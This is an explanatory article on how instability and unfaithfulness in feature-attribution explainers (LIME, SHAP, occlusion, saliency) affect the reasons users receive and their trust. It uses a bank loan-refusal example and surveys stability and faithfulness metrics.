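# How errors in interpretability methods affect the explanations users receive and their trust

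## Explanations, their errors, and what it means to trust them

Interpretability methods produce explanations of what an AI model did. A common form is the feature attribution, which scores each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) for its influence on one output. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the bank gives the applicant three reasons: debts above 40% of income, a missed payment last year, and less than two years in the current job. Suppose also that the refusal was right, because the applicant would not have repaid.

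The reasons can still be wrong. The model may not have used the job at all, in which case staying in it for another year before reapplying won't help the applicant. A second run of the same software on the same application might put the postcode third. The applicant can't easily tell, because all three reasons are the sort a loan officer would give.

### How explainers compute their scores

The software that computes such scores is called an explainer, to distinguish it from the model it explains. A much simplified version of the bank's model shows how explainers differ. This model outputs 1 (refuse) if an applicant has high debts, a missed payment or both, and 0 otherwise, ignoring the applicant's job. The applicant in our example has both high debts and a missed payment.

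The most direct explainer, occlusion, removes one input at a time and records how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this to an image classifier by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped, and if a ball was still in view, the classifier's top label became "tennis ball". Occlusion works badly when either of two inputs would be enough to produce the output. If an applicant's debts and missed payment are each enough for a refusal, removing just one doesn't change the decision, so both score zero even though nothing else caused it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, found the same problem with a procedure that deletes influential words one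 by one. It did badly on decision trees because changing a single word often didn't affect the prediction.

Their own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), changes many inputs at once. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, divide it into four steps. LIME cuts the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, table columns or patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the input with random parts switched off and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, and displays that model's coefficients as the scores. The fit minimises

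$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where f is the model, g is the linear stand-in, z is an altered copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts the copy keeps, and π is the copy's weight, which shrinks with its distance from the original input x.

The loan application has two problems, so there are only four copies to try. If all four have equal weight, the best-fitting line gives the debts and the missed payment 0.5 each. If each removal cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, the scores fall to 0.2 each. The model is the same in both cases, and only the analyst's idea of "nearby" has changed. Real inputs have too many parts to try every combination, so LIME draws a random sample, which differs from run to run. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this sampling noise. Nine years later, Knab and colleagues listed variation between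 repeated runs among LIME's known faults.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explainer SHAP on them. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one by one, and credits each feature with the change that it brings. The order matters. Measured against an applicant with neither problem, whichever of the debts and the missed payment comes first gets all the credit for the refusal, and the other gets none. SHAP averages over every order, so each scores 0.5. In general the score of feature i is

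$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

where F is the set of all features, S is a subset that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when the model has only the features in S.

The starting value and the scores add up exactly to the model's output. LIME doesn't guarantee this. The equally weighted line for the loan has a constant of 0.25 and gives 1.25 for an applicant whose actual output is 1. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values add up this way while giving absent features a score of zero and never lowering a feature's score when its contribution grows. Exact values take a lot of computation, since thirty features have more than a billion subsets. SHAP therefore relies on approximations, some of which assume that the features are independent of one another, which debts and income seldom are.

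Saliency maps use calculus instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of an image classifier's class score with respect to every pixel. The larger the size of a pixel's derivative, the more a small change to that pixel moves the score. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. But the derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. The bank's rule is flat on either side of its 40% threshold, so one euro more or less makes no difference to someone well above it, and the debts get a saliency score of zero.

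The applicant's debts have now scored 0 by occlusion, 0.2 or 0.5 by LIME, 0.5 by SHAP and 0 by gradient, all calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that users rarely see the choices behind the scores, such as how a feature's absence is defined. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features in the same order. They also warn against reading attributions as causes. A high score for debts does not mean that paying them off would reverse the decision, and in this example it would not, because the missed payment remains.

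### Faithfulness, stability and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the explainer, edits the input slightly or retrains the model. Some papers use "fidelity" or "correctness" for faithfulness and "robustness" for stability. An explanation error is a lack of faithfulness or stability.

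An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the others. An explainer that always returned the first three columns of the application form (account number, address, age) would be perfectly stable but unfaithful, and few people would believe it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its explanations can be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the model works, and they can differ from run to run if the generator picks its words partly at random.

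An explanation can be faithful to the model and still give absurd reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and LIME traced one prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The classifier probably did rely on these words, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A faithful explanation can also be unstable. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that a model's behaviour can change abruptly between similar inputs, and a faithful explanation then changes with it.

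A changed explanation is therefore not always an error. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers who treat instability as a sign of unfaithfulness assume that a model reasons similarly whenever both its inputs and its outputs are similar. But if someone reruns the explainer on the same model and input and gets different scores, at least one set of scores is inaccurate.

Users can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it. To judge its stability, they would need to run the method a second time. To judge its faithfulness, they would need to know how the model works, and Jacovi and Goldberg remark that they would then not need the explanation. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, even researchers depend on indirect tests whose results can vary between tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

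### AI errors and explanation errors

An AI error is a wrong prediction or wrong advice from the model itself. An explanation can be faithful or unfaithful whether the model is good or bad, so AI errors and explanation errors combine in four ways, each of which calls for a different response.

| | Explanation faithful | Explanation unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Follow the advice and use the reasons, for instance to decide what to put right before applying again. | Follow the advice if there are other grounds for it, such as a good track record. Do not act on the reasons. |
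| **Advice wrong** | Override the advice. The reasons may help to locate the fault. | Override the advice on the strength of outside knowledge or a separate check, because the reasons are no guide to the fault. |

The user does not know which cell applies, but a faithful explanation of wrong advice can help them find out. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. The group was small, and every student saw the same pictures twice, so a second look may account for part of the change.

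Unfaithful reasons are harder to catch when the advice is right, because nobody has cause to complain about the outcome. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its reasoning less. The harm comes later, when somebody acts on the reasons, like the applicant who waits a year in the same job. If the advice is also wrong, a convincing explanation can remove the last warning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying reasons are the ones the model used. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge to receive.

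### Trust, reliance and understanding

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's advice or overrides it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments on appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Understanding is how well the person grasps what the model does. One test is forward simulation, in which the person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation.

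People's trust in a source only loosely predicts how much they rely on it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people's trust ratings correlated with their tendency to follow the AI at r = .425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in following unexplained. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers kept them from asking the experts. According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), people can rely on a system without trusting it at all. For example, a clerk who has to use the bank's system may rely on it without trusting it.

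Greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In the husky experiment, the good result was that trust fell. In another example from the same paper, an image network labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier even though its top label is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. They distinguish trust in a model from trust in a single prediction, and their remark is defensible as a claim about the model. But for someone who has to accept or reject this particular label, the extra trust makes the wrong choice more likely.

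Appropriate reliance can also rise because people follow more advice from an AI that is usually right. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations raise the share of advice people follow from 70% to 80%, for right and wrong advice alike. The number of appropriate responses (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) then rises from 62 to 68, even though people are no better at spotting mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of input. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the gain is not evidence that explanations help people tell right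 advice from wrong.

Better decisions also don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the explanations look worse whenever the model is wrong, but the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

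### From the method to the decision

An explanation error can affect a decision only if it passes from the method to the display and then to the person. In the loan case, the method is the explainer, which gives every column of the application form a score. The display is the bank's letter, which puts the top three scores into sentences and leaves out the rest. The applicant reads the letter, believes some or all of it, and thinks better or worse of the bank. The applicant then decides whether to pay off the debts, wait, complain or try another lender.

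Some errors don't affect the applicant. If a rerun changes only the tenth-highest score, the letter stays the same, and a false third reason does no harm to an applicant who ignores it. But a small error can also have a large effect. If the third and fourth scores are 0.101 and 0.100 and a rerun swaps them, the letter gives a different third reason, and an applicant may stay in the same job for a year because of a difference of 0.001.

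## Measuring whether an explanation is stable

A bank that lists three reasons in its refusal letters can measure how often rerunning the explainer would change the list. Even if the list rarely changes, the reasons may not be faithful. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, note that a completely unfaithful explainer can get the maximum score on their stability measure.

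### How to run a stability test

A test has five steps.

1. Choose one thing to vary. The options are the explainer's seed (the number that fixes its random choices), a small edit to the input, and the training of the model.
2. Hold everything else fixed, including the explainer's settings.
3. Explain each of many inputs several times.
4. Compare the explanations of each input in pairs, using a measure that fits what the user will see.
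5. Judge the differences against a random baseline, which gives the size they would have if chance had set the scores or the ranking.

The second step matters because the meaning of a changed explanation depends on what caused the change. Knab and colleagues list small input changes, sampling, repeated runs and the underlying model among the causes of LIME's instability, and note that the person who receives the explanation can't tell which one is responsible.

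| What varies | What stays fixed | What a changed explanation means |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer's seed | Model and input | At least one set of scores is inaccurate. |
| Small edit to the input | Model and explainer's seed | The explanation may be unreliable, or the model may really treat the two inputs differently. |
| Training of the model | Input and explainer's seed | The two models may reach the same output in different ways. |

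Disagreement between two different explainers, such as LIME and SHAP, is a separate problem, since it can occur when both are perfectly stable.

Five runs on one input give ten pairs to compare, but the pairs are not independent because they share runs. Conti and colleagues used 50 runs per input. They found that fewer runs usually gave similar results, but on one of their four data sets, five runs made the features' scores look more clearly separated than they were.

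### Four measures of change

Suppose an explainer gives four features the scores 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17, and a second run gives the same features 0.17, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. The ranking reverses, although no score changes by more than 0.03.

The l2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists of scores:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

Here the differences are 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. Their squares add up to 0.002, and the distance is the square root of that, about 0.045.

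The top-k Jaccard distance compares only which features are in the top k, not their scores. It is 1 minus the ratio of the number of features in both top-k lists to the number in at least one. The first run's top three features are 1, 2 and 3, and the second run's are 4, 3 and 2. Two features are in both lists and four are in at least one, so the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the rankings at every depth, from the first feature alone to the whole list, and gives the upper ranks more weight. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the form

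$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^{d}$$

where d is the number of features, A is the share of the top ℓ features that the two rankings have in common, and p is 1 − 1/d. Identical rankings have an RBO of 1, so 1 − RBO serves as a distance. In the example the overlaps at the four depths are 0, 0, 2/3 and 1, which gives a distance of 0.48. That is the largest possible value for four features.

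The top-word flip rate is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring word changes. The example would count as one flip because feature 4 replaces feature 1 at the top.

The measures can give opposite verdicts on the same change. The following table compares the first run's scores with four possible second runs.

| Second run | l2 distance | Top-3 Jaccard distance | 1 − RBO | Top feature flips? |
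|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking reversed (0.17, 0.18, 0.19, 0.20) | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.48 | Yes |
| First two swapped (0.19, 0.20, 0.18, 0.17) | 0.014 | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Last two swapped (0.20, 0.19, 0.17, 0.18) | 0.014 | 0.5 | 0.05 | No |
| All scores doubled (0.40, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34) | 0.37 | 0 | 0 | No |

Doubling every score produces by far the largest l2 distance, but a letter that lists the top three reasons would stay the same. Swapping the last two features would change the letter but produces only a small l2 distance. The Jaccard distance fits best if the letter lists three reasons in no particular order, while RBO or the flip rate fits better if it names a main reason first.

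Rank-based measures also count a swap between nearly equal features as much as any other swap. In the example, all four features matter about equally, so arguably they should not be ranked at all. To address this, Conti and colleagues estimate the spread of each feature's scores over many runs and calculate how separate the spreads are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, which they set at 0.9. A bank could use k to decide how many reasons to rank in its letters.

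### Random baselines

A Jaccard distance between two top-three lists is hard to interpret without a baseline, which depends on the number of features. With four features, any two lists share at least two entries, so 0.5 is the worst possible distance. With sixteen features, two lists drawn at random would share no entries about half the time, so 0.5 would be a fairly good result.

One baseline is a random explainer, which assigns scores without using the model. Conti and colleagues ran one alongside the real explainers. Hwang and colleagues simulated their baselines. For the l2 distance, they randomly divided a total score of 0.4 among the features and calculated the typical distance between two such allocations. For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which randomly reorders a starting ranking, with a new ranking less likely the more pairs of features it puts in the wrong order. They tried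 several settings for each simulation and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold.

These thresholds are not equally strict. For four features, the l2 recipe gives a threshold of about 0.083, so the complete reversal in the example would count as stable. The top-three threshold is much easier to exceed. For one data set it is 0.298, while the smallest Jaccard distance above zero is 0.5, so any change in the top three exceeds it, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. Their top-three "exceedance" figures are therefore the percentage of pairs in which the top three changed. Part of the contrast they report between l2 and rank-based measures comes from the choice of thresholds.

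### Rerunning SHAP on the same decision

SHAP has to give the model a value for each feature that SHAP treats as absent. It takes these values from background rows, usually a sample of the training data. A different sample can produce different scores for the same model and applicant.

Hwang and colleagues tested how much difference this makes on four data sets with 392 to 45,960 records: two on credit risk, one on diabetes and one on income. They trained five kinds of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a number common in SHAP's official tutorials. They used five random seeds for the background and separately varied the seed for model training.

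The first example is a loan applicant in the German Credit data whom the model classed as a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run, the top three reasons were the amount of credit, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. The two lists have nothing in common, so an applicant given the first might ask for a smaller loan, while one given the second might build up savings. Over five runs, the score for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

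This applicant is an extreme case. In the median German Credit case, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. On average, explanations varied less between runs than this applicant's did, but the variation was still substantial. The figures below are for FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows and a fixed model.

| Data set | Records | Features | Pairs of runs with a different top three | Pairs with a different first reason |
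|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The share of pairs that exceeded the l2 threshold rounded to 0% on every data set. On German Credit and Diabetes, most changes affected the lower places in the top three. On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs disagreed on even the first reason for about two thirds of the people in the test data. With other models and ways of drawing the background on that data set, the top three changed in 10% to 65% of pairs, except with a clustering method called K-Means.

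Using separate seeds helps to locate the cause of instability. Retraining the model generally changed explanations more than redrawing the background did on the two small data sets, though not for every model, while redrawing the background had the greater effect on the two large ones. A lender with a few hundred records may therefore gain more from stabilising its model, and a lender with tens of thousands may gain more from improving the explainer's settings.

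Using more background rows makes the top three features more stable. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using the whole training set as background cut it to about zero. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with the whole training set and neural models, likely because SHAP also samples combinations of features. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible combinations, and SHAP tried at most 1,024 of them. The explainer seed did not fully control which ones it tried, so the German Credit results mix randomness from the choice of combinations with randomness from the choice of background rows.

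Repeating explanations takes computing time. One configuration on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor for 9,000 people, and five runs would take five times as long. One run takes about ten seconds per person, so repeating the explanation for a single letter takes little time.

#### Confident predictions

A confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation, so a bank can't safely rerun only the doubtful cases. The German applicant's explanation changed completely even though the model's prediction had a probability of 94%. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations. But the rankings for confident predictions also changed by amounts close to the random baseline or above it, and on Give Me Some Credit they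 were less stable than those for uncertain predictions in several kinds of model. This may be because the features' scores were all small and close together, so a slight fluctuation could reorder them.

#### Steadier backgrounds

K-Means groups the training data into clusters, and one typical profile from each serves as the background. Reruns produce similar profiles, so the explanations change much less. But 100 typical profiles are not a representative sample of the data, so SHAP compares the applicant with a different population and its scores have a different meaning.

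Hwang and colleagues compared these explanations with a reference that used the whole training set as background. On Give Me Some Credit, 78% to 90% of the K-Means explanations had different top three features from the reference, depending on the model. For the decision tree, the figures were 89% with K-Means and 6% with randomly drawn rows. The decision tree gives the most reliable comparison, because some of the neural networks gave different outputs in the reference runs, so the effect of the background can't be separated from that of the model. K-Means therefore gave nearly the same explanation each time, but usually not the one the full training set would give.

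The paper does not call this an error, because a compressed background defines a different quantity to estimate. The distinction is fair, but an applicant cannot tell from the bank's letter which population the bank used for comparison.

### Rerunning LIME

In *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022), two runs of LIME on the same photograph highlight different areas because LIME samples randomly.

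Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, DiCE (which is based on input changes that would reverse the decision) and a random explainer. They took 50 cases from each of four data sets and explained each case 50 times. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's ranking was at least as stable as LIME's in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the data set. The random explainer did at least as well as LIME in up to 20% of cases. It equalled DiCE in 34% to 96% of cases, so for many inputs DiCE's ranking was no more reliable than a random one.

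On two of the data sets, one of them on diabetes, SHAP's scores barely changed between runs. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found a different top three in 30% of pairs on diabetes data. The results probably differ because the two groups varied different things. Hwang and colleagues drew 100 new background rows for each run, while Conti and colleagues kept their settings fixed and attribute the near-identical scores to a large sample. A claim that SHAP is stable or unstable means little without the background size, the number of combinations tried and what changed between runs.

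An explanation's stability can also depend on the number of features. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) reran LIME and SHAP with ten seeds on 22 data sets of business and hospital records. Each record is a sequence of events, and the model predicts how the case will end. They measured stability with an index that is 1 when every run selects the same events. For a neural network, LIME's index ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 and tended to fall as the sequences grew longer (a rank correlation of −0.66). The lowest value came from a data set whose sequences averaged 152 events. Longer sequences give LIME more inputs to switch on and off, so a random sample covers less of the possible combinations. For boosted decision trees, the correlation was only −0.16.

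SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 data sets with the neural network. On three others it was much less stable than LIME, with an index of 0.23 to 0.34 compared with 0.77 to 0.83. But LIME's explanations for those three contained 76% to 89% of the events in a sequence, so they were bound to overlap, while SHAP's contained only 11% to 20%. Without a random baseline, a high index could reflect either real consistency or long lists. Yaacov and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which scored best on most of the data sets.

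### Small changes to the input

Early research on stability focused on changes to the input. According to Conti and colleagues, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola formalised the first stability metric for explanations of single predictions in 2018, on the principle that an explanation should change little when its input changes slightly. Gan and colleagues report that, in work by Ghorbani and colleagues, carefully chosen changes to an input could greatly alter the explanation without altering the prediction. For images, these changes could be too small for a person to see.

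Some instability can be detected only by editing the input, not by rerunning the method. For example, a saliency map computed from derivatives has no random step, so a second run on the same picture gives exactly the same map. It would score as perfectly stable on a rerun test, but Gan and colleagues note that such maps can differ drastically between similar pictures.

Later work qualified the early findings in two ways, the first of which concerns the metric. According to Conti and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) objected, as Jacovi and Goldberg did, that a model need not treat similar inputs similarly, and proposed dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input, the model's output or the model's internal representation of the input. Dividing by the change in output means that a large change in the explanation counts less against the explainer when a small edit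 also changes the output a lot.

The second concerns ordinary errors in data, which are far more common than deliberate manipulation. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added random noise of about 3% to data on telephone customers, loan applicants and employees, to imitate rounding and late reporting. They made 20 noisy copies of each of 100 records and explained every copy. All their models consisted of decision trees, for which SHAP can calculate exact values, so none of the variation came from sampling by the explainer. Their index of stability is 1 minus the average change in the SHAP values as a fraction of their original size, with the top-ranked features counting most.

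Most averages were high, with random forests scoring between 0.77 and 0.97. The weakest result came from LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on a data set about employees who leave their jobs. Leavers were rare in the data. Adding synthetic examples of them to the training set made the model better at detecting leavers but lowered its stability index from about 0.93 to about 0.70, and for some employees the index was close to zero. Models with nearly the same predictive performance could differ by more than 20 percentage points in stability, so a developer who checks only performance would miss the problem. The index does not check whether the noise also changed the prediction, so some unstable explanations may correctly describe an erratic model.

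### Flip rates for edited text

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on text. Six models classified 200 texts from each of three collections: short film reviews, long film reviews and news items. Some of the models were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which are encoders that convert a text into a numerical representation that a further layer can classify. The others were versions of Qwen and Llama, which are decoder language models that generate text, so the researchers had them choose a label. The researchers made 18 edited versions of each text, using six types of edit at three levels of severity, which gives 64,800 cases across the six models.

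The researchers used occlusion to score each word by how much the model's confidence in its original label fell when that word was hidden. They then compared the top-scoring word before and after each edit. The average rate at which the top word changed was 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders, but it depended heavily on the edit.

| Type of edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
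| Deleting words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffling nearby words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Replacing words with synonyms, or translating into German and back | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |
| All edits | 0.470 | 0.125 |

For typing errors (swapped or missing letters), the decoders' flip rate was 72% to 74% lower than the encoders'. Among the decoders, the rate fell from about 0.149 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 0.083 for the one with 70 billion.

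#### What the formula counts as a flip

The high rates for deleted and shuffled words may be partly an artefact of the paper's formula. The formula identifies the top word, the one with the highest score, by its position in the text, and counts a flip when that position changes. If "wonderful" has the highest score in the sentence "The food was cold but the staff were wonderful", the top position is nine. Deleting the first "The" moves "wonderful" to position eight, so the formula counts a flip even though the top word is the same. Shuffling can have the same effect. The paper doesn't describe any step that matches the words of the edited text to those of the original.

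The effect could be large. If an edit deletes k words at random but leaves the top word, and the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the chance that no word before it was deleted is 1/(k + 1). Deleting two words from a twenty-word sentence would then produce a false flip two-thirds of the time, and deleting twenty words from a 200-word review would produce one 95% of the time. The encoders' rate of 0.834 is about what one might expect even if the explanation never changed its top word.

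However, the decoders received the same edited texts, and their rate was only 0.198. The software may have matched the words without the paper mentioning it. The low rates for translated texts also suggest this, since translating a text into German and back would often move words around, unless it left most of the texts unchanged. Ties could also explain the decoders' low rate. When several words share the highest score, the researchers choose the leftmost. If a decoder is so confident that removing any single word makes no difference, every word scores zero and the first word is chosen both before and after the edit. The explanation would then look very stable even though the explainer had found no influential word. Zhang and colleagues considered whether extreme confidence might explain their results, but they checked this by keeping only the cases in which the label stayed the same, which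 does not rule out ties.

The paper also does not report training the encoders for these tasks or measuring their accuracy. RoBERTa's labels stayed the same in effectively 100% of its 10,800 cases, including those where a fifth of the words had been removed. A model with an untrained final layer could produce this result by giving every text the same label, and its word scores would be close to noise.

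Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also cannot separate the effect of model type from that of size, because the encoders have 110 to 125 million parameters and the smallest decoder has 7 billion. The problem of positions affects the result for typing errors less, because most typing errors do not change the word order, but the doubts about ties, training and size still apply.

Anyone repeating the test can avoid most of these problems by tracking each word through the edit, separately counting cases where the edit deleted the top word, and reporting how often words tied for the top score. Running a random explainer on the same edited texts would show how many flips the edits produce by themselves.

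The paper mentions user trust in its title but reports no experiment with users. Its only evidence about people is an unquantified remark that auditors objected to the encoders' explanations because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a risk warning.

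## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful to the model

A bank can check whether its refusal reasons are stable by rerunning the explainer and comparing the results. To check whether they are faithful, it needs an independent measure of how much each field on the application form affected the model's decision, and usually there isn't one. The model's weights determine exactly how it reaches an output, but they are thousands or billions of numbers, not one score per field. The bank could ask loan officers which fields ought to matter, but comparing the reasons with their answers would test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

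Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They predict how a change to the input should affect the model's output if the explanation is accurate, then make the change and check the prediction. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight such tests into a common notation, which the definitions below follow. In each formula, s(x) is the model's score for the output it gave on input x, such as the probability of refusal.

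### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test starts from the explainer's ranking of the features. The tester removes the top feature and runs the model, then removes the second feature as well and runs it again, and so on down the list. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. The average fall is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr)$$

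where S_k is the set of the k top-ranked features, x^{∖S_k} is the input without them, and L is the number of removals. Samek and colleagues, who introduced the measure for image classifiers in 2017, removed patches of nine by nine pixels by filling them with random values.

In an insertion test, the tester instead starts with an empty input or a blurred photograph, restores the features from the highest ranked to the lowest, and records how quickly the output recovers.

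Both tests use only the order of the features. An explanation that scores debts at 0.9 and a missed payment at 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores them at 0.51 and 0.49, so neither test can show whether the sizes of those scores are right.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations name a set of features, called a rationale, without scoring them. For example, an explainer might highlight six words of a film review. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for rationales in 2020. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the tester deletes the rationale R, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when the tester deletes everything else:

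$$\text{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

A good rationale has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. Testers usually apply these tests to a feature attribution by taking the k highest-scoring features as the rationale.

Long rationales have an unfair advantage, since one that contains the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0. Comparisons are therefore fair only between rationales of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues averaged results over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. Comprehensiveness has the same weakness as occlusion when a review contains two words that would each be enough for the prediction, such as "wonderful" and "superb", and the rationale names only one.

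### Infidelity

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does test the sizes of the scores. The tester makes many changes to the input, uses the explanation to predict how far the output will fall each time, and averages the squared errors:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here I is the change subtracted from the input and φ is the list of attribution scores. If every feature is either present (1) or absent (0), the predicted fall is the sum of the scores of the removed features. Lower infidelity is better.

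The prediction assumes that the effects of separate features add up. The result also depends on which changes the tester tries. If the tester removes only one feature at a time, occlusion always gets a perfect result, because it computes its scores the same way.

### The bank's rule as a test case

In the simplified bank model, the applicant's high debts and missed payment are each enough for a refusal, and the job has no effect. Occlusion therefore scored the debts and the missed payment 0 each, while Shapley values gave them 0.5 each. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

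The table adds a third explanation, which attributes the decision entirely to the debts. The scores in brackets are for the debts, the missed payment and the job. Where features tie, the deletion and insertion results are averages over the possible orders. The rationale consists of all features with a score above zero.

| Test | Occlusion (0, 0, 0) | Shapley (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Debts only (1, 0, 0) |
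|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, removing one problem at a time (lower is better) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Infidelity, removing both problems together (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion does best on only the first test, but its scores correctly imply that the applicant would still be refused after fixing either problem alone. Shapley values instead divide responsibility for the refusal between the two problems. The debts-only explanation does as well as Shapley values on insertion and sufficiency, because high debts are enough for a refusal by themselves. Unlike those two tests, comprehensiveness can detect that this explanation leaves out the missed payment.

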